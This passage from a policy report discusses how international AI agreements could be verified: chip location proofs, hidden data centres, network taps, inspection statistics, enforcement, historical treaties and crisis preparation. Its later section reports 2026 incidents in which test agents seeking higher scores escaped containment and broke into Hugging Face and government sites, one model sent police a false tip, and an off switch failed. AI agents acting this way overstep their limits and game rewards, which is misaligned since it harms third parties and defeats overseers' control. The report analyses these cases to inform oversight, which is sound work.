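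A chip could also help prove its location. Servers at known places would send it a message and time the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds there and back must come from within 1,000 kilometres. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

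### Looking for hidden data centres

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually releases its heat through rows of cooling towers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and, by the draft treaty's calculations, could reach the limit in about four months.

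Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for recognising data centres in satellite images that found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, of which the sample had only four. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two very large sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus, but following construction at a known site is much easier than searching a country for an unknown one.

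Electricity records help inspectors search for hidden data centers but are rarely enough to identify one. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out among shops and offices, but smelters and paper mills have similar loads, and so do some of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified. The inspected country's utilities would also have to hand over accurate records, and a hidden site could generate its own power.

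If a state deliberately conceals a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that it holds the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They used only open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to see more.

### Watching the chips that inspectors know about

Inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras at a declared data centre. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a forbidden computation leaves no physical trace in the building, unlike uranium enrichment, whose level nuclear inspectors can measure.

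*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), considers several technical ways to check compliance. Security features inside a chip could log what it does. These would give the fullest view of the chip's activity, but a government would have to trust that the manufacturer had not built in a back door, and data centres might have to replace older chips. Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use could work with existing hardware.

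A cruder option is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links can carry a model's answers to its users but not the far larger updates that chips exchange when many train one model together. Inspectors would need physical access to the cables but not to any code.

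Inspectors can also check records of training runs. The developer declares a run and keeps its data, its code and copies of the unfinished model. Inspectors then repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training to see whether they get the same result. They also compare the total declared computation with what the chips could have done.

This accounting has to be very accurate. In 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the records cover 6.9 million of them, the missing 4% is 300,000 chip-hours. Under the draft treaty's assumptions, that much time on H100s is enough to exceed 10²⁴ operations.

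In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. Progress since then has been small. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the engineering firm's own pilot, which puts network taps on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. It also describes a test site at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its results, including the failures. Amodo builds these tools and has an incentive to be optimistic, so the published failures will be a better guide to readiness than its own account.

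### Insiders and intelligence agencies

A whistleblower programme needs no new technology, but its success depends on how many people know about a violation. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87% with 200 people involved and 18% with 20. A government running a secret project would choose loyal staff and could threaten their families, which would lower the odds further.

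An agreement could offer whistleblowers money and asylum, and let inspectors interview staff without officials in the room. Inspectors can then check the accounts for contradictions. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detection might help but would be easy to abuse.

Intelligence agencies can look for any kind of violation without the other side's permission. Their findings are harder to use, because showing the evidence may expose its source, and other governments may doubt it after the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: on-chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Only the last three are available soon.

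None of the six would easily show whether a person had approved a military strike. If Trump and Xi ever write down the Shenzhen understanding, checking it would probably require command records that neither army would share.

### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Inspectors need to find out whether a developer kept a rule without learning much else. A model's weights are the product, so an inspector who could copy them could steal it. A data centre may also be used for military work, and exempting that work would give a cheater an obvious way to hide violations.

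Inspectors also have reasons to keep their tests secret. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) points out that a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. A developer who saw the questions in advance could also train the model to pass.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests a way to protect both sides:

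1. Network taps copy the data passing between the servers and turn each piece into a hash, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the data.
2. The inspectors receive only the fingerprints. The owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some fingerprints at random and ask for the matching data.
4. The owner loads that data into a sealed computer with no outside connection. It calculates the fingerprints again, so the owner cannot substitute harmless data.
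5. The computer repeats the work to see whether it matches the owner's account, and releases only an answer that both sides have agreed on in advance, such as "permitted" or "forbidden".
6. The operators wipe its memory.

Random checks can be effective even when they cover little of the work. If inspectors examine one piece of work in every thousand and a forbidden project needs 5,000 pieces, they have a 99.3% chance of picking at least one. To detect the violation, the sealed computer must still identify that piece as forbidden.

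Neither government would trust a chip that the other had made. Cankaya therefore wants several simple devices from different manufacturers to calculate the same fingerprints and compare the results. Harack suggests putting the sealed computer in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee.

Several parts still need work. The system needs guards and cameras to ensure that no cable bypasses the taps, and the sealed computer must not leak information through radio signals or sound. Chips can also produce slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation, so engineers have to tell harmless differences from false records. Cankaya's targets are for the equipment to cost less than a tenth as much as the monitored hardware and to take weeks or months to install, but nobody has yet shown that the whole system can meet them.

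A weaker version already works. The British AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have run tests on private data from more than one organisation without revealing any organisation's data to the others. They used confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that lets approved code process data without exposing it. Harack thinks this is probably secure enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against determined American or Chinese hackers.

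Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually replace some of the hardware used to check compliance. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) explains that such a proof convinces an auditor that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it or making the auditor repeat the calculation. Developers can use these proofs to show that an answer came from a particular model. Proving claims about training is substantially harder, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), because training takes far longer and often involves randomness.

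One newer kind of proof avoids most of that work. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), it can certify that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses, and the work involved does not grow with the length of training. Such a proof would suit a rule about what models can do. It would not show how many operations the training took, and no proof about a declared model can rule out an undeclared one.

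### Why ten inspections can still miss a violation

Suppose a government breaks the rules at a declared data centre, and each inspection has a 20% chance of finding the violation. Ten independent inspections would have about an 89% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰), even though each one would probably miss it.

Repeated visits help much less if they are not independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the cheater can defeat every visit, and that otherwise each visit has a 40% chance of finding the violation. A single visit still succeeds 20% of the time on average, but ten visits find the violation only about half the time. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) therefore recommends combining different methods, so that one covers another's weaknesses.

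Inspectors choose which sites to visit from a declared list, so they cannot find a violation at a hidden site, however many visits they make.

Clean inspections should therefore reassure a government less than they seem to. Suppose it initially sees a 20% chance that its rival is cheating, and thinks a cheater is equally likely to use a declared site or a hidden one. Ten clean inspections of the declared sites lower that estimate only to 12%, and further visits to those sites can never bring it below 11%.

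Baker and colleagues point out that a sensible cheater would look for the weakest part of the system, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance of catching it there. If intelligence agencies and whistleblowers together have a 15% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the whole system is about 15% effective against a cheater that can build one. At that point, money is better spent on finding unknown sites than on another inspection of known ones. Registering chips early also helps, because a state cannot equip a hidden data centre if it cannot divert chips to it.

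### From a query to a penalty

A technical mismatch does not prove that anyone cheated. Cankaya notes that a cosmic ray can alter a stored bit, and a cheater can falsely blame one for a mismatch. If the system checks five million pieces of work a day and wrongly flags one in a million, it produces five false alarms daily. If a government treated each one as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse.

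Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps in which the inspecting side can ask for an explanation, investigate one site, demand closer monitoring, have a cluster paused or impose a partial penalty. They add that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation, so the accused could not simply stall. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires members to switch off chips whose work inspectors cannot verify. This is a useful middle step because it removes the danger before anyone has decided who is to blame.

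Withholding chips can punish most countries, but it has less effect on China, which has shown little interest in Nvidia's H200. Newer chips would be a more attractive reward, but they would have to go into monitored data centres, or they could help the recipient cheat.

Countries without frontier laboratories may care more about access to models. Scher and colleagues propose offering members security and AI infrastructure for permitted uses. These promises need checking too, since a great power could promise its best model and supply a weaker one. Because remote access is easy to cut off, as June's suspension at Anthropic showed, withdrawing it is a strong sanction, but offering it is a poor inducement.

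If either great power cheated, the other could resume training. This threat is believable because neither power would need anyone's permission to carry it out, but doing so would restart the race for everyone. It would also be far too large a response to a late report or a few missing chips. For a minor violation, the other power could suspend one of its own obligations of similar weight until the violator complied. Against a smaller country, members could jointly stop selling it chips and renting it computing power, which works only if every important seller takes part.

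The draft allows force as a last resort. The threat might work against a country with one illegal data centre. Against the United States or China, it would risk the war that an agreement is meant to prevent, and the earlier objections to sabotage would apply as well. Force can also lead a state to hide its work. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put much more effort into the secret programme that inspectors missed.

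### Who judges a great power?

The draft's two-member council could act against Brazil, but an accused great power could veto any finding against itself.

If the International Atomic Energy Agency's board finds that a state has broken its nuclear obligations, it can report the state to the UN Security Council. It reported Iran in 2006, and the council imposed sanctions that December. If the board had reported a permanent member of the council, that member would have vetoed any penalty.

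The Chemical Weapons Convention separates the decision to inspect from the decision to punish. When one member demands an inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. This rule would not work in a council of two, because excluding both would leave nobody to vote. It also works only if members are willing to use it, and none demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

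The United States and China could borrow the principle by agreeing that certain inspections happen automatically. An outside technical panel could publish its findings, and each government would decide how to respond. The panel could not convict a great power, but its findings would make a false accusation or a false denial harder to sustain. The agreement could also let either side suspend a matching obligation, without a vote, if the other refused an inspection for, say, 72 hours.

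### A treaty that held and one that did not

The 1991 START I treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to 6,000 warheads each, as counted under the treaty's rules. The two sides exchanged lists of their missiles and bombers, inspected each other's bases at short notice and left dismantled bombers in the open for satellites to photograph. A joint commission handled complaints.

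The United States and Russia both reached START I's limits by the 2001 deadline. The strongest sign of compliance was that two independent sources, inspectors' counts and satellite images, matched the weapons lists. Some complaints remained unresolved when the treaty expired in 2009, but the US government concluded that Russia had kept to the main limits.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, signed it and then expanded its weapons programme through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

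In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Americans suspected a weapons accident but had no right to send inspectors. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Scientists later mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military compound.

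START I held partly because missiles are large and easy to count, and partly because both sides wanted the deal. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that the Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. It is much less clear that Washington and Beijing already see AI this way.

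Satellites can find the largest AI data centres and inspectors can count what is inside, as with missiles. A small hidden cluster is more like Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, because its equipment and staff have ordinary civilian uses. Outsiders learned the truth about the Soviet programme 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, from an accident with an implausible explanation and a man who had worked inside.

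## Preparing to act after a serious AI incident

The Sverdlovsk outbreak exposed a secret weapons programme, but the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspections. Some researchers nevertheless expect a disaster to lead to international controls on AI that years of diplomacy have not produced.

Their argument starts from the obstacles that led Chatham House to call enforceable agreements untenable. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, set out the remaining steps for the institute:

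1. In normal times, rivalry, weak institutions and commercial pressure block binding rules.
2. A sudden and visible disaster makes inaction cost more than cooperation.
3. Officials gain emergency authority and can get past the people who usually block new rules.
4. They use the institutions and draft texts that already exist, because they have no time to invent others.
5. Attention moves on and the opportunity closes.

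Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis, and they call their approach second-best. They compared three past crises. The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit every major economy at once. Central banks already had powers and experts understood the problem, and the crisis led to new rules for banks worldwide. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain improved its cyber defences afterwards, but little changed internationally because no institution was responsible for acting. COVID-19 officially killed more than 7 million people, yet governments argued over its origin, competed for vaccines and built no lasting system for similar threats.

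They conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce good rules if the problem is undeniable, all the major powers suffer, experts in the field have authority and a suitable institution exists. If each condition had an independent 60% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be only 13%. Preparation can most improve the chances of the last two. Raising those to 90% each would increase the combined chance to 29%, a large improvement but still too low for a government to rely on without another plan.

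Rival powers do not always need a crisis before they coordinate. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 without a disaster in either place to prompt them. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves accept that limited cooperation is possible now in narrow fields.

### Why a crisis might not help

A serious incident might come too late. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for the book behind the draft treaty, argues that a superintelligence would give no warning. Any earlier disaster would involve a weaker AI, and companies could use that disaster to argue for moving faster. If a terrorist made a virus with AI's help, for example, a developer could say that the world needed better AI to defend against the next one. This is a good reason not to wait for an incident, but preparation can still help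 because weaker systems can reveal the relevant problem, as OpenAI's agents did when they left their test environment.

A crisis could also deepen suspicion. Investigators could trace Chernobyl's fallout to one reactor, but an AI attack might leave them unsure whether a government, a criminal or an escaped agent was responsible. COVID-19 is the more worrying comparison, because the dispute over its origin made it harder for Washington and Beijing to cooperate.

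Finally, frightened legislators write broad rules that are hard to remove. Congress authorised military force three days after the attacks of September 2001, and presidents relied on that short text for the next two decades, including against groups that did not exist in 2001. An expiry date on emergency measures would help prevent this. Rules written after a crisis can also exclude the concerns of those who must follow them. After the 2008 financial crisis, poorer countries had to live with banking rules that they had little part in writing, and a wider group of drafters would help avoid repeating that.

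### Chernobyl, Hiroshima and Cuba

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. The IAEA's board decided on 21 May to have conventions drafted, and on 26 September governments adopted one on early notification and another on emergency assistance. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) took effect on 27 October.

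The drafters moved quickly because they could work from guidelines on reportable events and mutual assistance that the IAEA had developed in 1983 and 1984, which are included in its negotiating record. The agency's director, Hans Blix, led the effort, and the Soviet Union was already a member. In August, Soviet scientists came to Vienna and explained the accident in detail.

Both sides stood to gain. Moscow could repair its reputation and keep building reactors, while Western governments could reassure voters who had turned against reactors at home. Neither had to give up much. According to the IAEA, a state must report an accident's time, location and nature if radiation may cross a border and affect another country's safety. Reporting weapons accidents remained voluntary, although the IAEA conference noted calls for early notice of every accident that could affect radiation safety. States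 did not adopt a binding treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan.

After Hiroshima, governments also had a written plan and an institution to consider it. The UN created an atomic energy commission in January 1946, and by March a group of American officials and scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, had written a plan for international control of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present the plan, added penalties that no great power could veto. That July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two more atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll.

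The 1946 Baruch Plan failed because the Soviet Union would not submit to inspections while the United States kept its bombs. Good preparation could not have fixed that disagreement over the order of the steps. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* partly blames reluctance to act on uncertain warnings, but that explanation fits badly, since nobody in 1946 doubted what the bomb could do.

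The missile crisis of October 1962 frightened John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev, who both had nuclear weapons and could each expect to be destroyed in a nuclear war. Both men led the diplomacy themselves. People had been proposing a hotline for several years before the two governments agreed to one. Test-ban talks had begun in 1958, and the United States and Britain had put forward a draft partial ban two months before the crisis, so the negotiators in Moscow needed less than two weeks in July 1963 to settle the final text.

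Washington and Moscow succeeded partly by leaving out the hardest subject, underground tests. A ban on all tests would have required inspections, and Washington wanted seven a year while Moscow offered three. The partial ban covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It reduced fallout and made it harder for other countries to develop a bomb, but both powers carried on testing underground.

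Someone had prepared a text in all three cases, but only two succeeded, so having a draft was not enough. The successful agreements also required little of each rival. An AI crisis is therefore more likely to lead to a duty to warn than to a halt in frontier training, unless it convinces both leaders that continuing the training endangers their own countries.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents looked for ways to score higher, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR later found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists many of the other cases that companies, governments and researchers have since disclosed.

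| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Google model breaks into three companies during a test | May | 18 September | Google, after a newspaper's questions |
| Agents try to hack Canada's national archives | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September | Transluce, a research group |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian health-statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | The Australian prime minister |
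| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| An Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | 9 October | Anthropic |

Hugging Face noticed its intruders and told the public within days. In the other cases, the public did not find out for roughly three to four months. The Australian portal held only aggregate data, and the government said nobody's personal information had been accessed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. The Canadian attempts apparently failed, and Transluce could not confidently link them to OpenAI.

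Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins during tests. These cases may be less independent than they look. The same contractor, Irregular, ran both Google's and Meta's tests, and its spokesperson said the Meta case involved a fault that Anthropic had already disclosed.

The British AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions in ten of 122 test runs. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against reading this as a failure rate for ordinary products, because the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. In a separate case on 20 September, an automatic off switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), a summary by the law firm Fladgate.

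Experts disagree about how to describe the incident. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that OpenAI lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that words such as "rogue" obscure the difference between autonomy and a badly specified reward. Khlaaf may be right about the cause, but Hugging Face needed protection whatever the cause was.

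None of these incidents is known to have hurt anyone or stopped an essential service, so governments in 2026 have been responding to warnings rather than to a crisis. Every developer identified was American. Beijing could therefore treat the incidents as someone else's failure, and the condition that all the major powers suffer was not met.

### What the incidents changed

The incidents are more likely to have caused a response if the people behind it cite them and had not planned it before July. The table applies this test to the main responses up to early December.

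| Date in 2026 | Response | Link to the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | AI employees' letter on pacing | Uncertain: OpenAI had admitted its role only a week before |
| August | EU gains enforcement powers over general-purpose models | None: a 2024 law set the date |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay on pacing | Partial: he cites the attack and faster AI research |
| 21 September | Støre and Stubb's appeal | Strong: it cites escaped agents |
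| 25 September | US-China dialogue and incident channel | Partial: the leaders had agreed on AI talks in May |
| 26 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models | Direct |
| 28 September | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Indirect: the model's own behaviour in tests was the main reason |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Probable |
| 10 October | White House demands immediate reports of runaway agents | Direct |
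| 16 October | US agencies define "control incidents" | Probable |
| 9 November | Paris call | Partial: France had hosted an AI summit in 2025 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Direct |
| 19–20 November | Shenzhen understanding and promise of joint guardrails | Uncertain: the talks were already under way |
| By 20 November | California proposes emergency shutdowns and laboratory monitors | Mixed |
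| 30 November | Amodei's second essay and Anthropic's training delay | Mixed: he says no incident prompted the delay |
| 1 December | EU ministers call for a global agreement | Mixed |

The clearest effects were inside companies and the United States. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training a day after disclosing that its agents had used American government websites in unexpected ways. By November the company was monitoring its models across most uses and had accepted that isolated test environments alone could not contain them, according to *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026).

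The White House's new Super Intelligence Force made its demand a day after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had given police a false murder tip. Congress has not given the Force power to punish companies that stay silent, so TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* is premature in treating the demand as the end of voluntary reporting.

California has sued OpenAI, accusing it of testing a dangerous product without adequate safeguards. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major laboratory had found, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued five AI companies over the wider danger of losing control of AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*.

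*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) attributes the growing alarm in November to evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. That evidence may have prompted California's new proposals and the EU ministers' call as much as the escaped agents did.

The summer's other incidents are a more plausible cause of the White House meeting with AI leaders than the one Fladgate gives, OpenAI's decision to hold back its new model. The accord came one day after OpenAI announced that decision, so officials had probably begun work on it earlier.

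Internationally, the incidents produced appeals and perhaps a more urgent tone between Washington and Beijing, but no binding agreement. If governments moved as quickly as they did after Chernobyl in 1986, they would adopt a convention in mid-December. A closer comparison is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which harmed few people and crossed no border. It led to American reforms but no treaty. But the American nuclear industry also set up a body to inspect its members' plants, and operators around the world copied the idea after Chernobyl. The new reporting practices and outside evaluators of 2026 could prove useful in the same way.

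### What to have ready

**Draft texts.** Governments agreed in 2016 to phase down a group of powerful greenhouse gases partly because an American-led draft had been ready for years. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that draft agreements have a fixed core, optional parts to suit the crisis, and existing bodies to enforce them. For AI, the core could be a duty to warn other governments, preserve evidence and help an investigation. An optional part could suspend for 60 days the training of models similar to the one involved in the incident. The suspension should lapse unless both governments renew it, so that a hasty rule doesn't last for decades.

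Each government needs a named official, and a deputy, who can demand a company's records, restrict a dangerous system and call the other capital. Wilkinson and colleagues propose emergency powers that start automatically under defined conditions, with courts able to check their use. They also want safety institutes to form rapid-response teams with allies. Companies need similar plans. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a framework in which staff agree beforehand on the warning signs and on who does what. Companies should also test their equipment, as the failed off switch in September shows.

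**Agreed thresholds.** California's attorney general counts about 80 incidents at OpenAI, while Fladgate repeats a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands. These totals mean little without a common definition of an incident, which experts in Business Standard's *Global coordination, clear standards key as AI scales* (2026) had already called for in February. Schwab and colleagues identify three gaps in reporting rules: no way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report, no duty to report near misses, and no way to escalate a case because its harm would be irreversible. The attempts on Canadian, Australian and American government sites show why the first gap matters, since each looks minor alone and no single government could see the pattern they suggest together.

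American and Chinese officials could rehearse the Chengdu hospital case in a joint exercise, with each side holding only part of the evidence. The organisers should measure how long it takes to reach the right person, stop the agent and agree on a public statement. One version should include a false accusation, which may be the fastest way for an accident to become a confrontation.

Air crash investigations offer a good model for a trusted body to establish the facts after a serious AI incident. The country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation, and the country that built the aircraft may send a representative. The aim is to prevent another crash, so the investigators leave blame to the courts. If an American AI agent damaged a hospital in China, Chinese investigators could lead and American engineers could take part.

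The UN panel cannot demand a company's logs, so the two governments would need to choose the investigators and agree on their access before an incident. Eurasia Review suggests that each record should cover the agent's task, the limit it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and what harm followed. Investigators could practise on near misses, using the same form.

### Telling preparation from delay

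A government can promise to prepare for a crisis as a way to avoid acting now. The easiest way to check is to ask what officials would do if the crisis came tomorrow. Real preparation, unlike a working group with no deadline, gives them a number to call, a text to sign or a power to use.

A limit on frontier training may have to wait for a crisis, because neither great power will accept one today, and it is sensible to draft it in the meantime. But other measures don't need a crisis. Congress could require companies to report escaped AI agents within a day, for example, and it wouldn't need Beijing's consent. Holding such a law back until after a disaster would only delay it and leave investigators with less evidence when the disaster came.

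By this standard, the American agencies' definition of a control incident counts as preparation, because a company or a foreign institute can use it immediately. The September appeal has so far led to a study of next steps, and the Paris call has led to plans without a timetable. The joint guardrails still have no public text. Supporters of these three efforts can fairly reply that they are only weeks or months old. A scheduled exercise or a published draft in early 2027 would be good evidence that they are more than a way to delay action.
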